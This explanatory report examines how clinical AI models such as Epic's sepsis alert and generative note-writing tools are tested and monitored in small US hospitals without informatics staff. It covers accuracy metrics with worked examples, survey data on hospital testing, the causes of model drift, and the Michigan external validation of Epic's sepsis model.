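# Who Monitors Clinical AI Models in Hospitals Without Technical Staff

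## Clinical models in hospitals without informatics staff

A clinical model is software that turns patient data into a risk score, an alert, a recommendation or a piece of text that staff use in care. Predictive models estimate, for example, how likely a patient is to fall, return to the hospital within a month of going home, or develop a dangerous infection. Hospitals use generative models to write visit notes, discharge summaries and replies to patients. Many models of both kinds run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record software, and the company that sells the EHR often supplies them too.

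Any of these models can be inaccurate if a hospital's patients differ from those in the developer's data, and a model that worked in its first year may stop working when treatments, patients or software change. Large hospitals employ informatics staff, who can extract patient data, measure a model's performance and change its settings. Many small hospitals have no such staff. At those hospitals, a clinician, the vendor, a larger partner hospital, an outside testing laboratory or a regulator would have to notice if a model went wrong, and it isn't obvious that any of them would. Most of the evidence on this question comes from the United States.

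Consider a hypothetical hospital that belongs to no larger system and has 25 beds, the maximum for a critical access hospital (a US federal category of small, mostly rural hospitals). Its EHR scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. Nobody at the hospital chose this model, which came with the EHR and was turned on during installation. Two IT staff look after the network, logins and printers, and a nurse compiles the quality reports. None of them has ever seen the model's scores listed alongside patients' outcomes, or would know how to produce such a list. Staff at some other hospitals may not even know they have a model. Telehealth Resource Centers' *"AI-Enabled" Without the Hype*, a guide for rural and community providers, warns that many organizations already use AI "sometimes without realizing it", because it is part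 of software they bought for other reasons.

### How a score becomes an alert

During a patient's stay, the model repeatedly combines current chart data, such as temperature, heart rate, laboratory results and age, into a single score. When the score reaches a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen. Often the vendor sets this threshold by default.

Here are ten invented patients, with the threshold at 40%.

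| Patient | Predicted risk | Alert? | Developed sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | yes |
| B | 60% | yes | no |
| C | 50% | yes | yes |
| D | 40% | yes | no |
| E | 30% | no | no |
| F | 15% | no | no |
| G | 10% | no | yes |
| H | 8% | no | no |
| I | 5% | no | no |
| J | 2% | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that the model flags. Three patients developed sepsis and the model flagged two of them, so its sensitivity is 67%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition. Two of the four flagged patients developed sepsis, so the PPV is 50%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 10%, the model also flags patient G and sensitivity rises to 100%, but it produces seven alerts for three cases and PPV falls to 43%. Every choice of threshold involves a tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms,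 and the right choice depends partly on how many false alarms the night shift can investigate.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three patients with sepsis (A, C and G) and seven without make 21 pairs. A scores above all seven patients without sepsis, C above six and G above three, so the model ranks 16 of the 21 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.76. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an outside validation in which a sepsis model from Epic, the largest US EHR vendor, had an AUROC of 0.63, and describes this as far below the advertised performance.

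Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five patients given a 20% risk should develop sepsis. Ten patients are too few to check this at each level of risk, but their predicted risks add up to 3.0 cases, which matches the three that occurred.

Suppose a software change halves every score. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.76. But the model now predicts 1.5 cases instead of 3, and only patient A reaches the threshold. Sensitivity drops to 33% and PPV rises to 100%. The nurses would see fewer alerts, all of them correct, and might well conclude that the model had improved.

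That example also shows why some measures are harder to get than others. To calculate PPV, the hospital only has to look up the patients who set off alerts. To calculate sensitivity, it also has to find the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. AUROC and calibration require a stored score for every patient.

### The four tasks of oversight

Somebody has to notice that something is wrong with a model, confirm it, find the cause, and then change the model or switch it off. These tasks require different skills and different access to data.

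Noticing a model's errors is the part of monitoring that takes the least technical skill. Doctors and nurses can do it with their clinical knowledge and the charts they already use. For example, a nurse might get five sepsis alerts in one night for patients with nothing worse than a bladder infection, or a doctor might diagnose sepsis in a patient for whom no alert appeared.

A single miss proves little, though, because every useful threshold misses some patients with sepsis. To confirm a problem, someone has to define sepsis in advance, then collect several months of patient data, including each score and its time, the alerts and the eventual diagnoses. The times matter because a score that rises after the doctor has ordered antibiotics is too late to be a warning. Most of this data should be in the hospital's own EHR, but extracting it requires a database query or a custom report. Someone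 then needs to know enough statistics to distinguish a decline in the model's performance from chance variation.

Finding the cause of a problem usually takes both the hospital and the vendor. The laboratory may have started sending a result under a new code, so that the model receives a blank, or the vendor may have released a new version. Whoever investigates needs the list of inputs, the version history and ideally a description of the training data, most of which the vendor holds. The hospital knows about local changes that the vendor may not, such as a switch to a different laboratory.

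If the hospital has administrator rights in its EHR, someone with those rights can raise a model's alert threshold or turn off the alert in minutes. Refitting the model to local patients requires the developer or a data scientist. If the alert is turned off, a clinical leader also has to decide what replaces it, because nurses who have relied on it for two years may have stopped the manual screening they did before.

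The 25-bed hospital can probably notice a problem and may be able to switch the model off, but it cannot confirm the problem or trace the cause. Its managers would be acting on suspicion, and people tend to delay decisions like that.

### What hospitals report about their own testing

The best national figures come from a survey that the American Hospital Association, a trade body, sends to every US hospital. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses two rounds of the survey for the federal office that oversees health IT policy. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals responded, or 51% of those in the analysis, down from 58% in 2023. The answers are self-reported, and the chief executive passes the form to whoever knows most about the hospital's IT, typically the chief information officer. The analysts weighted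 the answers for size, ownership, region and similar traits, but not for whether a hospital has informatics staff. Hospitals without such staff may well be less likely to answer a long IT questionnaire.

The table below shows the 2024 results. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive models and give the share that had tested or monitored all or most of those models.

| Hospitals | Use predictive models | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after installation |
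|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| System members | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

"Bias" here means, for example, that a model raises more false alarms for patients of one race than of another.

The brief's headline figures are higher, at 82% of hospitals testing for accuracy, 74% testing for bias and 79% monitoring their models. Those figures count any hospital that had checked even a few of its models. The brief's chart splits the 82% into 71% that tested all or most models and 11% that tested some or few. The breakdown by hospital type is not labeled this way, but its rows average about 71%, so it must use the stricter count. An independent hospital that tested one model out of five is therefore not included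 in the 41%.

Few hospitals said they test nothing, but 15% answered "don't know" about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. If those answers stayed in the denominator, as the brief's notes imply, only 3 to 5% answered "none". So when a hospital didn't report any testing, it was usually because the person who knew its IT best didn't know whether it tested. That answer is hardly better than "none" for catching a bad model.

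Accuracy testing varies more with system membership than with hospital size. Hospitals with 400 beds or more are only 9 points ahead of those with fewer than 100, whereas system members are 35 points ahead of independent hospitals, up from 22 points in 2023. The share of system members testing for accuracy rose from 66% in 2023 to 76% in 2024, while the share of independents went from 44% to 41%. The change among independents probably isn't real, because the 2024 figure is based on only about 170 independent hospitals that use models, and sampling error alone could move it by seven points either way. Membership also affects whether a hospital has models. Brian Whitacre, an economist quoted in Oklahoma State University's *Closing the AI divide* (2026), says a link to a larger network is often a major factor in whether a rural hospital adopts AI.

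The figures for system members, however, may not reflect testing at the hospital itself, because the question asked what share of models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". A critical access hospital could truthfully answer "all" if its parent had tested the sepsis model on patients at a 600-bed hospital two hours away. Two results suggest that many answers are of this kind. Among critical access hospitals that use predictive models, 90% get some from their EHR vendor, but 44% also report models that are "self-developed". A 25-bed hospital is unlikely to have built a model, though its parent system may have. For-profit hospitals also give almost the same answer to all three testing questions (83%, 83% and 81%), which suggests that head offices answered for whole chains.

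Testing by a parent system has some value and may be the best help available to a small hospital, but it is not local validation, which means measuring a model's performance on the hospital's own patients. The brief doesn't separate the two, and it gives no figures for independent critical access hospitals, such as the 25-bed hospital. Their rate of testing is presumably closer to 41% than to 59%.

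*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts the number of nonfederal general hospitals at 4,376, about 30% of them critical access. If half of the critical access hospitals use predictive models, that makes roughly 650, of which around 350 either don't monitor most of their models after installation or can't say whether they do. These are rough estimates from survey percentages, but the order of magnitude should be right.

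### Missing expertise and missing patients

In the journal *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues reported similar results from the 2023 round. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and of these 61% tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher margins or belonged to health systems. Nong commented that poorer hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients, which would make the hospitals that most need local testing the least likely to do it.

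Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip testing AI for accuracy and bias because of cost, a lack of technical capacity, the absence of any financial reward, an underestimate of the possible harm and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. These are the researchers' suggestions, not survey answers. Which reasons apply affects what might help, because paying for a data analyst would fix the lack of capacity but wouldn't change the belief that testing is optional.

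More money would not give these hospitals more patients to collect data from. In *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown and Davis (2025) searched for every study since 2010 on developing, using or evaluating AI in rural American health care. They kept 26 of 2,792 search results, of which 14 concerned predictive models and 12 concerned data systems that might support such models. The most common obstacle, reported in half of the 26 studies, was unreliable or insufficient data. A lack of data science expertise was reported in eight studies, and a lack of technical infrastructure in seven.

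Only four of the fourteen modelling studies put a model into use. Two of those were classed as implementation studies, and both reported that shortages of money and technical resources hindered adoption. Only one study tested a model at a geographically separate site. In the studies that found a significant difference in performance between rural and urban patients, the models did better on urban patients. Brown and Davis reviewed only 26 studies and did not grade their quality, so the results suggest that models do better on urban patients but don't establish by how much.

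In earlier work, widely used sepsis and readmission models performed unevenly across hospitals within a single system. A small hospital therefore has less reason to rely on its parent system's test results.

### Generative models in small hospitals

Small hospitals were slower to adopt generative AI at first. In the 2024 survey, Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their EHRs. The share was 26.8% among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 24.0% among critical access hospitals and 16.3% among independent hospitals, compared with 38.5% among system members. Use depended heavily on the EHR vendor. Generative AI was in use at 48.8% of Epic's customers but only 3.0% of customers of CPSI/Evident, which sells mainly to small hospitals.

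Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI with hospitals that planned to within a year. Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them were 12 percentage points less likely to have already started using generative AI than those that did only one of these things. Hospitals that did none of them were also slower to start, so recklessness alone doesn't explain the pattern. A one-time survey can't show causes, but the results suggest that adoption depended more on what the vendor had ready than on the hospital's ability to check it.

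*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 69% used predictive AI. The 77% includes tools outside the EHR. The figure comparable to the 31.5% from a year earlier is 61%, still nearly double. With other hospital traits held equal, critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely than others to use predictive models, but for generative models the gap was 3 points and could be due to chance. System membership still made a difference of 16 points.

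The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of visits, at 73% of hospitals. About a third used AI to write discharge summaries, and a third used it to summarize charts at nursing handoffs. Among hospitals with generative tools, 85% had some from companies other than their EHR vendor, so a small hospital may now have to contact several suppliers about faulty models instead of one.

A discharge summary written by one of these tools has no threshold or score, so sensitivity and AUROC don't apply to it in the form described above. To confirm that a tool leaves out drug allergies, somebody has to compare a batch of summaries with the charts. A small hospital's doctors and nurses can do that, though the hospital would have to make time for it in their schedules. Research offers little guidance so far. Brown and Davis found no study of a generative model in a rural American setting up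 to April 2025.

More models are coming, as states are spending part of the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program on AI for rural providers. Zionts and Tahir (2026) report in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* that it is unclear how well the states will track the results. Richwine and colleagues give no figures on testing, so the 2024 figures for predictive models are still the most recent. The American Hospital Association (2026) asks hospitals in its 2026 survey questionnaire what share of their generative tools they have evaluated and whether they routinely use a sepsis algorithm.

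## How a working model goes wrong after installation

A model can perform badly at a hospital because it never worked there, or because it worked at first and then became less accurate. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* treats both as a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the patients it scores, and calls a mismatch of place "setting drift" and a change over time "temporal drift". This report uses "drift" only for change over time, because the two problems need different responses. Someone has to refit or replace a model that never suited the hospital, but if a model drifted, something changed, and it may be possible to identify and reverse that change.

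Hospital staff can distinguish drift from a poor initial fit only if they have a measurement from around the time of installation. Suppose the 25-bed hospital checks its sepsis alerts for the first time in year three and finds that 12% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model has drifted if that figure was 25% in the first year, but it was a poor fit from the start if the figure was always 12%. The hospital has no first-year figure, so its staff wouldn't know whether to look for a recent change in the laboratory or complain to the vendor about the model.

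### Changes in patients and changes in risk

X stands for a model's inputs, such as age, temperature and laboratory results, and Y for the outcome, such as sepsis. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is among the hospital's patients. P(Y given X) is the chance that a patient with particular inputs develops sepsis. A risk model estimates P(Y given X) and usually stays fixed until someone updates it. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay* uses "data drift" for a shift in the inputs or outcomes and "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between them, but other authors use both terms more loosely.

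If only the mix of patients, P(X), changes, a model that predicts every patient's risk correctly will still do so, but its performance figures can get worse. Say a model flags 100 patients a month, of whom 50 have a 60% risk of sepsis and 50 have a 30% risk. About 45 of them develop sepsis, so the PPV is 45%. A year later, 20 of the flagged patients have a 60% risk and 80 have a 30% risk. Now about 36 develop sepsis and the PPV is 36%, though every predicted risk is still correct. Real models are also less accurate for some kinds of patient than for others, so their accuracy can fall if P(X) shifts toward patients whose risk they already predicted poorly.

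A model's predictions become wrong when the probability of the outcome changes for patients with the same inputs, written P(Y given X). For example, if a new treatment cuts these patients' risk from 60% to 30%, a model that still predicts 60% is 30 points too high.

### A different mix of patients

A hospital's mix of patients changes when a neighboring hospital closes, a surgeon leaves or a new virus arrives. This mainly changes P(X), the distribution of the model's inputs. Nurses who answer the alerts would probably notice a change in how many they receive, and whoever compiles the quality reports could check the admission lists for changes in patients' ages and diagnoses.

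The best-documented case is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model across four health systems. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day (9%). Three weeks after it, the model flagged 1,363 of 6,634 (21%). Part of the rise in the share of patients flagged came from healthier patients staying away after hospitals cancelled elective surgery. But their absence alone could have raised the share to only 14%, and it couldn't have increased the total number of alerts, which rose by 43%.

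Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been right because the remaining patients were sicker. At the University of Michigan, the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses reported too many. Clinicians there noticed the change, and the hospital had staff who could act on their complaint. The share of patients flagged generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones, as expected with fewer patients. In a full 25-bed hospital, the same change would raise alerts from about two a day to five.

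### New habits in treatment and testing

Many of a model's inputs depend on what doctors decide to do. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, so a model fitted to their records will associate the order itself with a high risk. If the hospital then adopts a policy of testing more patients, many orders will no longer mean that a doctor suspects sepsis. A smaller share of patients with a lactate order will have sepsis, and the model will raise more false alarms.

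When a new policy on lactate testing disrupts a sepsis model, the visible signs are a jump in the number of tests, followed by a fall in the model's positive predictive value (PPV). The medical director who signed the policy knows exactly when it began but may not know that the sepsis model uses the test results.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organization and found that declining performance was more strongly associated with changes in whether and when data arrived than with changes in the patient population. The sample is small, but the systems were in routine use, and nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds during the study.

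### Broken and altered data feeds

Laboratories can report lactate in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL) or millimoles per liter (mmol/L), and 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. A model might expect mg/dL and add 20 percentage points to a patient's predicted risk if lactate is above 18. If a very ill patient has a lactate of 36 mg/dL and a predicted risk of 25% based on the rest of the chart, the model predicts 45%, which is above the 40% alert threshold.

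Then the laboratory installs an analyzer that reports in mmol/L, so the same patient's result is now 4. The model treats this as 4 mg/dL, adds nothing, predicts 25% and produces no alert.

A doctor who opens the chart sees "4.0 mmol/L" and recognizes it as high, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. The change is visible in the model's stored inputs, where the average lactate drops to a ninth of its old value overnight. The laboratory manager knows about the analyzer, and the vendor could see the drop if it monitored inputs, but the nurses would only see fewer alerts. If the units had changed the other way, from mmol/L to mg/dL, nearly every patient would have appeared to have a dangerous lactate, and the extra alerts would have exposed the mistake within a day. In both cases the patients are the same, but the recorded X has changed, and so has P(Y given X), because a recorded "4" now means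 something different.

Missing data can be just as hard to notice. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, set up the second version of Epic's model. When the entry for oxygen delivery is blank, the model assumes that the patient is breathing room air. That is sensible for most patients, but if the oxygen feed broke, the model would score a patient on high-flow oxygen as if they were breathing room air, perhaps without any error message.

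Kopanitsa found that missing and late inputs were early signs of trouble, while measures based on outcomes lagged because diagnoses take time to reach the record. Counting missing inputs requires no diagnoses and very little statistics, but it requires access to the model's input data.

### New codes and definitions

American hospitals switched in 2015 from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the codes they use to record diagnoses. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around that time. The number of patients recorded with a diagnosis shifted immediately by more than 20% in one in six diagnostic categories. A model that uses past diagnoses as inputs would have received different data about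 the same people.

A coding change appears as a jump on a date the billing staff would know. The supplement recommends that routine IT procedures flag any institution-wide change that affects the data going into a model, and it gives this job to a governance committee. A 25-bed hospital may have no such committee, and its billing staff may not know which models use the codes.

Y can also change when the outcome is redefined. Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The share of hospital visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that switched definitions between two annual checks could therefore report a marked improvement or decline in a model that hadn't changed. Outcomes based on laboratory values may be steadier than outcomes based on discharge codes. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of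 Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports shifts in calibration for delirium and sepsis, which were identified from codes, but kidney injury, identified from laboratory values, behaved differently. The paper suggests that coding practice may explain the difference but does not test this.

### Vendor updates and thresholds

Sometimes the model changes while the patients and the data stay the same. The vendor installs a new version, or an administrator changes the alert threshold. The number of alerts then jumps or drops on the day of the change. The vendor knows when it installed a new version, but the hospital may not know unless someone reads the release notes.

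Updates are common, at least in imaging. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration had received software-version updates. That figure does not cover the models inside EHRs.

A new version of a model may need a new alert threshold, and the right one differs between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four health systems that had each fitted the second version of Epic's model to their own patients. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another. If a hospital that needed a threshold of 14 copied 37 from another hospital, its nurses would get fewer alerts and miss many of the sepsis cases that a threshold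 of 14 would have flagged.

### When the alert prevents the outcome

A model's measured performance can also fall because the model is useful. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. The nurses respond to the alerts, and the treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 50. Only 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate, so the measured positive predictive value (PPV) is 20%, although it would have been 50% without the extra treatment.

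Measured sensitivity falls too. If 10 unflagged patients also deteriorate, the model's true sensitivity is 50 out of 60, or 83%, but the hospital will measure 20 out of 30, or 67%. A failing model produces the same declines, but here flagged patients receive more treatment than before and fewer patients deteriorate overall. Clinicians know about the treatment, but they can't identify the 30 patients it saved, because a saved patient looks the same as a false alarm.

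Ansari, Baur, Singh and Admon call this problem "confounding medical interventions" in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (*NEJM AI*, 2025). They took a published model of patient deterioration and simulated what would happen if clinicians treated more of the flagged patients and the treatment worked more often. The model stayed the same, but its measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24, which is much worse than guessing. This happens because if treatment prevents deterioration in nearly everyone with a high score, most of the patients who still deteriorate have low scores. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026), Ansari, Baur and Admon warn that a hospital that took such figures at face value might update or abandon a model that was helping its patients.

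Retraining the model on this data can harm patients. In the example, the new data contain 100 patients with alarming charts, of whom only 20 deteriorated. A model retrained on those records without accounting for the treatment would give similar patients a risk of about 20%, which is below the 40% threshold for an alert. If the nurses then stopped giving the extra treatment, 50 in 100 would deteriorate again, 30 more than when the old model's alerts prompted treatment.

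Doctors can also make a model's predictions come true by acting on them. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs. The model gives a stem-cell transplant patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital's cutoff is 10%, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the developers retrain the model, and it predicts a 0% chance of survival.

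A model can remain accurate while decisions based on it harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with slow-growing tumors because a model predicts that they will live longest. Fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the patients who benefit less. The survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model still distinguishes them well.

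van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting with one yes-or-no input and a treatment that everyone or no one previously received, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after installation has not improved any treatment decision. If it had changed outcomes, its old predictions would no longer match them. Real hospitals are messier than that, but the result is awkward for anyone who hopes to judge a model by its accuracy figures alone.

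### Remedies for misleading figures

The most direct remedy is to hide the model's output for a random selection of patients and measure its performance on them. Ansari and colleagues accept that this gives accurate estimates, but hiding alerts that have become part of normal care may put those patients at risk. A hospital could instead track outcomes such as deaths. But deaths may not fall if clinicians ignore the alerts or have no effective treatment, and they may fall because of the season or another change in care.

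Another proposal is to add the treatment as a model input. This works only if the model accounts for every reason that treated patients differ from untreated ones, which Ansari and colleagues say is rarely true of published models. Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, so a model may associate treatment with higher risk, and its predictions may end up even further from the outcomes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, who call the underlying problem "performativity", have developed charts that signal a change in performance but don't show how large it is.

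Ansari and colleagues propose estimating what would have happened without the model. Their correction for PPV is:

true PPV = measured PPV − (effect of the model on the overall rate of the outcome ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, the model flagged 10% of the 1,000 patients and prevented 30 deteriorations, an effect of −0.03. Subtracting −0.03 ÷ 0.10 from the observed PPV of 0.20 gives a true PPV of 0.50.

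Nobody can observe the −0.03 directly, so the hospital has to estimate it from the treatment's effect and the share of patients treated. If treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 30 percentage points on average, and the share treated rises from 5% to 15% after installation, the estimate is (−0.30 × 0.15) − (−0.30 × 0.05), or −0.03. In simulations with a million patients, the corrected sensitivity, PPV and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag) stayed close to their true values.

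The 30 points are hard to estimate from hospital records because someone has to adjust for everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and no test can show that they have succeeded. The method also assumes a yes-or-no outcome, a single prediction per patient or stay, and clinicians who respond only to the alerts, so it doesn't suit a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

Balcarcel et al. and van Amsterdam et al. both favor trials that randomly assign some units or caregivers to use the model and others to work without it. Such trials are expensive and can take years, during which the model may go out of date. The 25-bed hospital can't realistically carry out any of these remedies on its own. Its best chance of an undistorted measurement was to run the model in silent mode before switching on the alerts, recording scores without showing them to clinicians, but it switched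 the alerts on during installation.

### How often deployed models drift

There is no good estimate of how many clinical models deteriorate or how quickly. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations. These came from several fields, so the figure is weak evidence of how many clinical models will fail. The article treats decline as a risk rather than a certainty.

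The largest recent study of a model in real use comes from the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for former military personnel. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) used records of 7.2 million veterans to examine a score that predicts hospitalization or death within 90 days. It found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018. But from 2016 to 2021, which includes the first year of the pandemic, the share of patients in the top tenth of scores who were hospitalized or died within 90 days (the PPV) fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, equivalent to about 18,000 more false positives.

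Most of that decline occurred because the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the model kept flagging the top tenth by predicted risk. PPV would have dropped to about 14.5% even if the model had caught the same proportion of these cases. Staff still had to follow up the extra false positives. Kolla and colleagues also found that the AUROC stayed stable while calibration became poor among the patients with the highest predicted risks.

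Calibration also worsened while AUROC held up in a study by Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They built a model on 2016 and 2017 data from an Australian emergency department and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 in the original data. But its average calibration error roughly quadrupled, and its forecast of the beds needed each day, almost exact at first, was off by 7.4 on average. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed much of this decline. Retraining every three or six months cut the bed error to between 4.0 and 4.5. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, a similar simulation for children, reports a calibration error of 0.052 without retraining and 0.031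 with weekly retraining.

Other studies found little or no decline:

- Dutta and colleagues measured the AUROC of their sepsis model every week for about 24 weeks and detected no drift. The model was in silent mode, so its alerts couldn't affect the outcomes.
- *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested Hong Kong models on patients from 2018. A model built on data from 2008 still had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one built on data from 2017.
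- *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest fall in AUROC when a model of death after surgery moved from research data to live use.

These results suggest that a model's age matters less than changes in the conditions where it is used. Performance can hold steady for years while care stays much the same, then change within weeks when a pandemic arrives. A new laboratory system might well have the same effect, so checking the model after every known change is probably more useful than reviewing it once a year.

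None of these studies measured drift at a small independent hospital. The Boston system includes two critical access hospitals, but they had 102 sepsis cases between them, or about four a week, which is too few for a weekly AUROC to be reliable.

### Generative tools

The most worrying change to a note-writing assistant is probably a replacement of its underlying model. The vendor may rely on another company's language model, and either company can change its part without the hospital doing anything. The screen looks the same afterward, but the notes may be longer or leave out different things. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how such a replacement affected a hospital's notes.

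AI-written visit notes are also hard to monitor because there is usually no later outcome to check them against. A sepsis prediction can eventually be compared with a diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is late or badly coded. If a note leaves out a drug allergy, later events will reveal the omission only if it causes an injury and someone traces the injury back to the note. The nearest substitute is to measure how much text doctors change before they sign. But doctors may make fewer edits either because the tool has improved or because they have stopped reading closely, and the number of edits doesn't show which. Mistakes in signed notes also become part of the chart, where the next AI-written summary may repeat them.

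If the vendor allowed it, a hospital could detect a large change in the assistant by running the same few visit recordings through it every month. Small differences in the output would not prove that the assistant had changed, because these tools can word the same visit differently each time.

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough to monitor generative AI, and calls for continuous checks for changes in its behavior. These checks can take considerable work. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in which reviewers examined 1,469 encounters and found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 (7.8%). Of those recommendations, 67 had reached the final documentation. A later randomized trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in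 treatment failure after 14 days, so patient outcomes alone might never have revealed the errors. The clinics would have to repeat the review to learn whether a new version of the model had changed the 7.8% rate.

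## What happened with the Epic sepsis models

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company built it from about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The data came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each chart entry by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) cites a customer-only Epic document that puts the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

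To check that figure, a hospital needed stored scores, a definition of sepsis and people who could test the scores against that definition. The University of Michigan had all three.

### The Michigan study

In June 2021, about three years after the release, Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

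At Michigan's alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the hospitalizations it flagged, 12% involved sepsis (the PPV). Flagging 18% of hospitalizations at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model caught a little less than twice as many as chance would.

The study had at least twelve authors, whose degrees included medicine, nursing, engineering and economics. One was Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI. The team left out hospitalizations in which a real alert could have appeared, so that treatment prompted by the alerts couldn't distort the results. Even with these people and this data, the study came out 20 months after its last patient went home.

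Michigan's nurses had noticed the excess alerts early in the pandemic, but the study's main finding was about alerts the model failed to give, which no nurse could have counted from the ward.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical setup without the "validation, analysis, and tuning" that hospitals must do before deployment (Tech Brew, 2021). Epic also told Healthcare IT News that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms.

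The argument about thresholds is weak. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended, and Singh said that many other institutions used 5 or 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed more sepsis cases than the 67% it already missed. Changing the threshold also would not have changed the model's AUROC of 0.63.

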